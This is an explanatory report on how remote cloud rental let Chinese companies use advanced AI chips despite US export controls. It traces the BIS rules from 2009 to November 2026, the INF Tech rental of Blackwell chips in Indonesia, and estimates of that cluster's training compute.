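# Remote cloud access as a route around AI chip export controls

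## Chips, clouds and export law: the basics

Remote cloud access means using a computer chip in another location over a network. Most cloud computing works this way and raises no question of export law. It became a problem for US export controls because the United States restricts who may receive the most powerful AI chips, and for four years those restrictions applied to the physical chip. A company in Shanghai that needed a US license to buy such a chip could generally rent time on one lawfully in a data center in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, narrowed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

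### Which chips, and why

Accelerators, also called AI chips or GPUs, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it performs well on a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Both use computing power, or compute.

In its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justifies the controls by saying that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, run cyber-espionage, disrupt computer networks and spread disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order changed the official term.) BIS was more specific in its May 2025 guidance, where it named nuclear weapons, hypersonic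 missiles and "cognitive" electronic warfare, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes the controls since October 2022 as an effort to limit the compute that companies based in China can obtain for frontier models, the most capable ones, for civilian as well as military purposes. The same accelerator can train a shopping assistant or a model that picks military targets, so the chip rules start from how fast a chip is.

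BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to the agency's *Definitions of Terms*, the first digit gives one of ten categories (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter gives one of five groups (A is equipment, assemblies and components). ECCN 3A090 covers the chips themselves. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain such chips, and a single chip over the limit brings a whole server under 4A090. Some older entries, such as the one for encryption equipment, now have a ".z" paragraph for products that also reach the chip limits.

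BIS gave 3A090 its present paragraphs a and b in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, paragraph a covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density, meaning TPP per square millimeter of silicon, is at least 5.92. Paragraph b covers a slower tier of chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, are exempt from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800.

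TPP is speed weighted by precision. Its building block is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, which the industry counts as two operations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and the bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Manufacturers usually advertise 2 × MacTOPS as TOPS or FLOPS, so the calculation is usually just the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. The speed used must be the "dense" figure, because the regulation excludes the speedup that many accelerators get from skipping zeros in suitably prepared data.

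Take one H100, the Nvidia accelerator that serves as a common yardstick. On its data sheet Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the version known as SXM. That is the "sparse" speed, with the zeros skipped. When it introduced the chip, Nvidia (2022) put the gain from sparsity at a doubling, so the dense speed is half the advertised one:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

At 16 bits, the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same as at 8 bits. At 64 bits, a precision used for scientific simulation, it performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives only about 4,300 TPP. That is below the threshold, but the rule uses a chip's highest TPP, which for the H100 is 3.3 times the threshold. The chip's area is 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19. A server with eight H100s has about 127,000 TPP. The November 2026 rule on remote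 access applies above 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s.

### How a rental works

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes cloud compute as computing power that customers rent over the internet, without physical access to the chips. Cloud companies sell it at three levels, which differ in how much the customer runs itself.

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a company rents raw machines, such as a hundred servers with eight accelerators each and a fast network between them. Its engineers log in, install their own software, copy in the training data and start the run. The cloud operator keeps the power and cooling on and replaces parts that fail. "GPU as a service" is a trade name for renting out accelerators this way. With platform as a service (PaaS), the operator also provides a managed environment that divides the work among the machines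 and restarts it after a crash, while the company brings the data and the model design. With software as a service (SaaS), the company does no training and pays to use a finished application, such as a chatbot built on someone else's model.

IaaS matters most for export controls because the tenant decides what the chips compute, and so gets most of what an owner would get. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their users run, though they are technically able to. Nvidia's H100 makes monitoring somewhat harder because it supports "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's data and programs while they are in use. Even then, an operator would know how many chips a tenant occupies and for how long.

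Co-location is legally quite different from cloud access, though the two look similar from outside. A co-location facility leases out space, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers. The customer possesses the chips, so the rules on delivering chips apply to it directly.

A full chain of parties in a rental looks like this, though one company often fills several of the roles.

| Party | Part in the rental | Physical hold on the chip |
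|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the accelerator | Until sale |
| Server builder | Mounts accelerators in servers | Until delivery |
| Data center owner | Provides the building, power and cooling | Houses it; sometimes owns it |
| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and sells time on them | Usually owns or leases it |
| Reseller | Buys capacity in bulk and sells it on | None |
| Tenant | Uses the chip over the network | None |
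| Tenant's ultimate parent | Sits at the top of the tenant's ownership chain | None |

A tenant registered in Singapore may belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which in turn belongs to a company in Beijing. The Beijing company is the ultimate parent. A chip maker may know only the server builder that placed the order, and an operator that sells through a reseller may never learn who the tenant is, let alone who owns it. Several tenants can also share one chip, since an operator can split an H100 into as many as seven parts for different users.

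During the rental, the chip stays in its rack and only information crosses a border. The customer sends in data and code and gets back results, including the model's weights at the end of a training run. The weights of a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. US law generally does not stop the weights from leaving. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created an ECCN, 4E091, for the weights of certain models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for accelerators. But BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry, as Morrison Foerster reports.

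Some uses require physical possession of the chip. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. A drone cannot depend on a link to a distant data center, because an enemy might jam it. Tan judges cloud compute "more than sufficient" for training frontier models, analyzing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. These uses include most inference as well as training.

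The division is not strict, because a developer can train a model on rented accelerators, copy the weights home and run the model on hardware it owns, including hardware inside a weapon if the model is small enough. But a tenant depends on the operator, which can end the service. If the operator is American, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also allows the US government to collect information from it about foreigners abroad, which Tan counts among the arguments for leaving remote access open. An army would presumably hesitate to put secret work on such machines. But according to Tan, Chinese commercial customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years.

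### How US law follows a chip

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) that the act covers three kinds of movement: export, reexport and in-country transfer. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Indonesia is a reexport. Handing it to another company inside Indonesia, or putting it to a new use there, is an in-country transfer.

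Many accelerators never pass through the United States; the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the H100, for instance. The EAR address this through foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules, and the one for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide.

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The ECCN classifies the item, and the EAR sort destinations into country groups. The most important group here is D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Hong Kong. The chip rules add Macau. Accelerators also need a license for many countries in groups D:1 and D:4.

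A chip bound for an unrestricted country can still need a license because of who will receive it. Nobody may send controlled items to a foreign party on the Entity List without a license. Since November 2023, the chip rules have also required a license for an accelerator if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary, for example, cannot receive an H100 in Singapore without a license. Exporters came to doubt whether this headquarters requirement was still in force, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the EAR before BIS stopped enforcing that rule (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it was (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

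End-use controls require a license when the exporter knows that somebody will use the item for certain purposes, such as building missiles or supporting military intelligence. They can apply even to an item that would otherwise need no license for that country. Under the EAR, knowledge includes having reason to know and being aware of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid liability by not asking. Morgan Lewis points to a July 2025 settlement, the first of its kind, in which an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty on that basis. BIS's published warning signs include a customer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The controls on listed items and on Entity List parties are stricter, since an exporter can violate them without such knowledge.

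An export that requires a license can go ahead if the exporter applies and BIS approves the application under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will nearly always refuse, while "case-by-case review" means that it may approve the export, possibly with conditions. In January 2026, BIS moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

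Export controls still apply after a chip is delivered. Besides the rules on reexport and transfer, General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, use, store, finance or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A change of use can also require a license. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center that bought accelerators for local customers needs a license if it later starts supplying large volumes of compute to Chinese-owned companies, even if the chips stay where they are. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license. Chips inside the United States are harder for BIS to control because, as Tan notes, a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even when the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company.

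Before that rule, an ordinary rental did not count as any of the three movements that ECRA covers. BIS had long treated shipping hardware abroad, or offering software for download there, as an export. It treated remote use of a machine or program differently, and had held in advisory opinions since 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reviews those opinions.

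## Why the 2022 and 2023 rules left rental legal

Long before it restricted any AI chip, BIS set out its position on cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions about how the EAR apply to a particular business. The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 did not change that position. They restricted more chips, countries and buyers, but each restriction applied only when someone shipped or handed over a chip.

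### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008, BIS received a letter with five questions about grid and cloud computing, two fairly new services that let customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. The most important question was whether such a service was subject to the EAR if the provider transferred no controlled software or technology. BIS (2009) answered that it was not, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The EAR govern items, and BIS did not regard computing capacity as an item.

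This also meant that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer took stored data or results home, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. By the same reasoning, a provider would not be the exporter of model weights that a customer trained on its machines and then copied to China.

BIS did set two limits. A provider that sends controlled software or a nonpublic technical manual to a customer is exporting that software or technology. US persons also need a license for any service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, even if the service involves no controlled item. This second limit probably caught few ordinary rentals, because it applies only when the provider knows how its service will be used, and the letter to BIS had described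 a provider that could not see which programs its customers ran.

The second opinion, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", is dated 11 January 2011. A deemed export happens when somebody in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. BIS held that a cloud company that employs foreign administrators is not a deemed exporter when a customer stores controlled technology, such as designs, with it. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the first two opinions put the burden of compliance on the cloud user, not the provider.

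In 2014 someone asked BIS whether the same reasoning covered finished software offered through a "cloud-based storefront," where the program stays on the server and customers use all its functions remotely instead of downloading it. The software included encryption programs that some foreign governments could not receive without a license. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) answered that a foreign user of a US server sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software is exported. There was therefore no basis for requiring a license, even for those governments.

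So a foreign ministry that needed a license to download a program could use the same program over the internet without one. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* illustrated the oddity with Adobe Photoshop, which a foreigner can use on a US server just as if it were installed at home. The lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014) thought the opinion completed the series, because companies selling software as a service now knew they could serve customers abroad without export licenses.

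BIS had accepted that a remote user might get everything an owner gets. Its test was whether anything controlled had been transferred. None of the letters concerned accelerators, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts might bring different obligations. BIS could have argued in 2022 or 2023 that renting a thousand accelerators to train a frontier model was unlike anything it had been asked about in 2008, but it did not.

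### October 2022: controls that stopped at China's border

The first chip rule took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 3A090 for chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers containing them. The original 3A090 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second threshold because developers train large models on many chips that constantly pass results to each other. A chip that met both thresholds needed a license for export to China or transfer within it, which BIS would normally refuse.

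This requirement depended on the destination, so it did not apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad. For the rule's first year, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company could buy H100s for a data center in Singapore without a license, unless the subsidiary was on the Entity List or another control applied. The gap was therefore wider in that first year, because it included purchases as well as rentals.

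BIS also added an end-use control for supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the volume of a room 20 meters square with a 3-meter ceiling. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach the limit:

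100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493

They would fit easily into such a room. Anyone who knew that certain chips, computers or other listed goods would help build, run, maintain or repair such a machine needed a license, and no license exception was available.

The supercomputer end-use control covered only a supercomputer "located in or destined to the PRC", though it looks closer to a control on computing power because it concerns a whole machine and how people use it. A cluster of 1,500 H100s in Malaysia was outside it, even if a single customer in Shenzhen used every chip around the clock. BIS evidently expected the new end-use section to add little to the chip list, since it predicted five extra license applications a year under that section, compared with 1,600 for the newly listed chips and computers.

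The rule was strictest for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, several national supercomputing centers and the AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime. BIS extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made goods destined for them. These restrictions, too, applied only to goods. BIS had made no exception in 2009 for customers on the Entity List, so a supercomputing center that could not lawfully receive a single US accelerator could still rent large numbers of them through the cloud.

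### October 2023: controls that followed the owner

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its second rule on 25 October 2023, a year after the first, and it took effect on 17 November. BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were working around the first rule by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and by using and operating data centers outside China that contained such chips.

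BIS responded first by rewriting the chip thresholds. Nvidia had easily designed around the limit on data exchange by selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS replaced that limit with the present tests of TPP and performance density. To prevent diversion through third countries, it also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. BIS would generally approve applications for destinations other than Macau and the D:5 countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places.

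That exception was part of a larger change, the headquarters test, which applied even in countries where other buyers needed no license. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to keep training AI models. It gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider with a data center abroad.

So BIS was already thinking about remote computing when it wrote the test, and it responded by restricting who could receive the chips but not who could use them. The test also had gaps for purchases. A new license exception let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies receive the slower tier of chips, and some fast chips not made for data centers, as long as no military user or use was involved. BIS also did not define "headquartered", and it asked the public whether exporters could get the information needed to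 determine where a foreign company's parent was.

A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that customers in China could move their work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and that without a multilateral control even US partners might supply the equivalent of a supercomputer this way. The commenter asked BIS to clarify its intentions in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

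Instead it asked for advice on what rules might be needed for customers who use infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to develop large AI models with both civilian and military uses, perhaps above some threshold of parameters, training compute or training data. It asked cloud companies how they would recognize such a customer and whether they could comply with further rules, including know-your-customer requirements. Under the headquarters test, an exporter can look up a buyer's parent, at least in principle, but to recognize the training of a dangerous model, a cloud company needs to know something about what its customer is computing.

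*Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised against controls on US companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, partly because the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying possibility, a Chinese cloud company running its own data centers abroad. It was reasonable to worry more about ownership, since an owner, unlike a tenant, can move chips, hide them or lend them to an army. For training a model, though, the difference is small, and a company barred from buying a cluster can lease a whole one, as several of China's largest technology companies later did.

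### Buying and renting the same chips in Singapore

Suppose a Beijing company wants its Singapore subsidiary to use 1,000 H100s in early 2024. The subsidiary can try to buy the servers, or a Singaporean cloud operator with no Chinese parent can buy them and rent them to the subsidiary. An exporter's lawyer would work through the following questions in order.

| Question | Subsidiary buys the servers | Operator buys the servers | Subsidiary rents them from the operator |
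|---|---|---|---|
| Does a controlled item go to a new place or a new holder? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Are the chips over the limits? | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Does Singapore as a destination require a license? | No | No | Does not arise |
| Is the recipient's ultimate parent headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau? | Yes, in Beijing | No | Does not arise |
| Result | License needed, presumption of denial | No license | No license |

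The subsidiary's purchase fails on the fourth question because of who its parent is. It would fail even if the servers came straight from a factory in Taiwan, because in 2023 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to such chips anywhere in the world when they are for a company with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The operator's purchase passes every test. When the subsidiary signs its rental contract, the chips are already in the rack, so the inquiry ends at the first question and the parent's identity has no legal effect.

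Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule limited how much computing power an operator could rent to one customer, and under the 2009 letter, the operator had no reason to ask who owned the subsidiary.

Some rentals were still illegal. If the subsidiary took possession of the servers, that counted as a transfer even if the contract called it a rental. The restriction on services for weapons also remained. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS went further in 2025 and warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if it might enable military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in a D:5 country or Macau. Either restriction was unlikely to affect an ordinary commercial tenant.

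### The May 2026 guidance

For about a year after BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether even the purchase in the table needed a license. The rule had moved the headquarters test for the faster tier of chips from section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end uses, to section 742.6. An exporter could therefore reason that section 744.23 no longer contained the test for a chip like the H100, and that BIS was not enforcing the version in section 742.6. The doubt concerned only the faster chips, since the rule had not moved the test for the slower tier.

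BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied. The test dated from November 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. The promise applied only to chips that were not for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

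BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. These activities resemble those listed in General Prohibition 10, which covers items involved in a known violation. BIS presumably wanted to avoid shutting down machines whose owners had misread the rules in good faith.

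The guidance concerned exports and did not mention rental. In June 2026, BIS had just confirmed that a subsidiary's chip purchases were restricted, but the subsidiary could still generally rent the same model of chip from a nearby non-Chinese operator.

### Data centers abroad and data centers in the United States

The Singapore example shows one gap. A second concerns data centers on US soil, and the law behind it is different.

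A chip in Singapore has usually crossed a border to get there. BIS has authority over the chip at that point and can ask where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. The gap arose because BIS did not also ask who would later rent the chip. When a US supplier sells a chip to a data center in Virginia, BIS has no such opportunity to ask, because the sale is not an export. When a customer in Shanghai later logs in, the opinions of 2009 and 2014 apply, and the 2014 opinion dealt specifically with foreigners using a server in the United States.

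| | Data center in a third country | Data center in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does delivery of the chip involve an export or reexport? | Usually | Not if the supplier is also in the United States |
| Could a Chinese-owned company buy the chip there without an export license, from November 2023? | No, for the faster tier | Yes |
| Could it rent the chip there? | Yes | Yes |
| Could BIS regulate tenants through its power over chip exports? | Yes, for exports it chose to license | No |

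The second row shows perhaps the strangest result. After November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary could not buy an H100 in Singapore without a license, but export law did not stop a similar subsidiary from buying one in California, as long as the chip stayed in the United States.

Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies use data centers in third countries, but much less information about their use of US ones. He thinks they probably also rent in the United States but prefer to go elsewhere because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. This is plausible, but evidence may also be scarce simply because the EAR at the time gave US operators no general duty to find out who owned their tenants or report it.

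Tan argues that if the government closes only the foreign gap, Chinese customers will have a reason to move their work to US data centers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new remote access controls as covering foreign data centers, so this risk remained in 2026. BIS would need a broader statute to regulate remote use inside the United States as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is partly intended to provide that authority.

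### What BIS could have done with license conditions

BIS could have restricted rental from data centers abroad without waiting for Congress. Tan points out that it could have required buyers, as a condition of chip export licenses, to keep certain customers off the machines, but had not historically done so.

One of the five questions in the 2008 letter concerned License Exception APP, which allowed exporters to send certain computers abroad without a license on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not have access to them, "either physically or computationally". BIS answered that this condition still applied when the new owner used the computer to sell a service outside the EAR, and that a similar condition in an ordinary license would work the same way. BIS could therefore control such a service through conditions on the computer's export, even though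 it had no power over the service itself.

BIS then made a broad exception to this condition, which it considered impractical where a cloud spread its work over many systems and nobody could tell which one a user was on. That description fit the clouds in the letter but fits a modern accelerator cluster less well, because an operator that reserves 1,000 H100s for one tenant knows which machines they are.

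However, BIS can attach conditions only to sales that require a license. After November 2023, a data center in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates needed a license for accelerators because both countries are in group D:4. BIS could have approved the sale on condition that no Chinese-owned company rented the chips. In Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan, an operator without a D:5 or Macau parent needed no license, so BIS would first have had to create a license requirement, either for those countries or for data centers that served certain customers. It tried the first in the AI Diffusion Rule and did the second in November 2026. Tan is therefore right about BIS's authority, but for Southeast Asia, where much of the known renting took place, BIS would have needed a new rule as well as new conditions.

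In January 2026, BIS published a license policy in the Federal Register for certain chip sales to China and Macau. The policy requires the recipient to check its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorized parties from gaining remote access. For a time, a company in China that bought chips under this policy had to screen its remote users, while an operator in Singapore that had bought faster chips without a license did not have to.

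It is uncertain why BIS held back for so long. Tan suggests the choice was strategic. Remote access did not yet seem an imminent threat, and leaving it open preserved business for US companies, a view into Chinese AI work and the option of threatening a restriction later. That would explain the inaction, but it is an inference from what BIS did not do. In October 2023, the agency itself wrote that it was worried and had not decided how to respond.

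### The first reports of rental

Press reports in 2023 and 2024 showed that cloud companies and their customers understood that the rules allowed rental. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. It also described a sector of smaller providers with Nvidia servers around the world, some based in the United States and many in Europe and Asia. A rule that bound only US cloud companies, which CSET had argued against, would therefore have left Chinese customers with many other suppliers.

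In 2024, Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents, in which public bodies announce what they want to buy, and found that at least eleven state-linked entities had sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services. These tenders are more direct evidence of demand than sellers' offers. Tan cites the same number and stresses that such arrangements were legal.

Eleven is a minimum, and a tender doesn't prove that an institution got what it wanted or show how many chips it used. Still, the finding weakens the idea that only private companies with commercial products were renting. In justifying the 2022 rule, BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion made it hard to tell civilian from military users. That argument was strongest for customers such as state-linked institutions, which were openly seeking computing power. The reports gave little idea of the total amount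 rented. Firmer figures came with the larger commercial deals, including the roughly 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used through a data center in Indonesia.

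## INF Tech's rented cluster in Indonesia

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced how INF came to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without a US license. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes most of the Journal's findings.

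### From California to Jakarta

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 GB200 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom operator, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, with links fast enough for software to treat them almost as one machine. The 2,304 chips cost roughly $43,000 each, including the rest of the server. Indosat had installed the racks at its site in Jakarta by October 2025, with INF as the tenant.

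Aivres found INF as a customer for Indosat, which bought the servers only after INF had signed a contract to rent them. According to Tom's Hardware, representatives of Fudan University sat in on the negotiations, though only INF signed the contract.

PC Gamer, in *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...*, writes that the servers reached China. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Tom's Hardware and Tan both place the chips in Indonesia. PC Gamer also reports that export lawyers told the Journal the arrangement complied with US rules, which they are unlikely to have said if someone had shipped 32 racks of Blackwells to China without a license.

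### Why no license was needed

The first sale took place inside the United States, so it was not an export and the headquarters test did not apply, regardless of who owned Aivres.

The most awkward fact about the deal is Aivres's link to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. A later New York Times investigation described a closer connection. According to *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Indian news agency IANS, Inspur renamed its California business Aivres after the listing and kept the same offices and staff.

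Asia Times points out that Aivres itself is not on the list. In 2025 the US government extended its controls to subsidiaries in which a restricted Chinese company held a majority, then suspended the extension under a one-year truce with China. A one-third stake would not have met that threshold anyway. But US law also forbids anyone to buy restricted products on behalf of a listed company, so the legality of the first sale depends partly on whom Aivres was buying for. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business, according to IANS, but no result is known.

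The second sale, to Indosat, was an export, and the racks were well over the chip limits. Indonesia was not in any of the country groups for which accelerators needed a license, and Indosat was not on the Entity List. Only the headquarters test could still require a license. That test is harder to apply to Indosat than to the operator in the Singapore example, because Indosat's two main owners are Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China. The sale needed a license if CK Hutchison counted as the ultimate parent, but not if Ooredoo did.

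A second possible objection to this sale is that Indosat bought the racks for INF. The headquarters test covers chips that are *for* a Chinese-owned company, and Indosat ordered these racks after INF, a Chinese company, had agreed to use them. The usual answer is that Indosat was the recipient because it owned and ran the machines, while INF received only a service. The lawyers who spoke to the Journal evidently accepted a similar argument.

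Timing also helped. The racks were in place by October 2025, during a year-long period when exporters doubted whether the headquarters test still applied to the fastest chips. Freifeld (2026), in *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, reported for Reuters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have been buying such chips outright during that period. A chip industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. The estimate is anonymous and very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, INF was more cautious in renting chips than the companies whose subsidiaries bought them.

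In the last step, INF rented the racks, which stayed in Jakarta under Indosat's control. Under the 2009 advisory opinion, INF therefore received no controlled item, and its Shanghai headquarters made no legal difference. Only the restrictions on weapons and military intelligence still applied.

Tom's Hardware says the deal was legal because INF, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List. For INF and Fudan, this probably mattered less than it seems, since listed companies could also rent. But if INF had been listed, the sale to Indosat would have been much riskier, because Aivres knew before it shipped anything that INF would be the tenant.

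In its November 2026 rule, BIS made assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese-owned customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable". The lawyers' 2025 opinion is therefore the best available reading of the old rules, though no court has tested it. The same deal would need a license under the new rule.

### What the companies said

INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. It also criticized the Biden administration's controls, saying they cost taxpayers money and helped foreign rivals. Aivres did not respond.

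Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, face the same regulations: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." That was a fair description of the law at the time. In their statements, neither Sinha nor Nvidia said that anyone had looked into what INF would compute. Nvidia's check covered its partners, and INF was two steps further down the chain.

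According to PC Gamer's summary, a former Biden-era Commerce Department official told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the US government a chance to scrutinize the customers buying chips. The official said that by not enforcing the rule, the government had left due diligence to the companies. Tom's Hardware goes further and says the rule would have prevented the deal. The official's version is more convincing, because the rule was a licensing scheme and BIS could have approved the sale.

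### What 2,304 Blackwells can compute

The training compute of a cluster is the product of four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

A single job could use 2,304 chips, assuming that INF has access to all of them and that a fast network connects the racks. Nvidia rates each Blackwell in a GB200 rack at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ dense 16-bit operations per second, about two and a half times the speed of an H100.

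Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other, or while engineers restart a run after a failure. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a competent team. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives:

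2,304 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A less efficient team that managed 25 percent would get 1.1 × 10²⁵. A team that trained at 8 bits, where the chip runs twice as fast, would get 2.7 × 10²⁵ at 30 percent. Reasonable changes to the assumptions all leave the answer somewhat above 10²⁵.

The compute behind a finished model can be estimated from the other side:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

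Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on making a prediction and about four on working out how to adjust its weights. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

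6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

INF's cluster could do in under 17 days what took DeepSeek a little under two months. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which have slower links between chips, while INF had slightly more chips, each much faster.

A comparison with 2026 is less exact because the leading American developers do not generally publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It also found that training compute for leading models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. Another year of fourfold growth would give about 2 × 10²⁷ operations for a frontier model of mid-2026, but this extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction.

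| Training run | Operations | Time on INF's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
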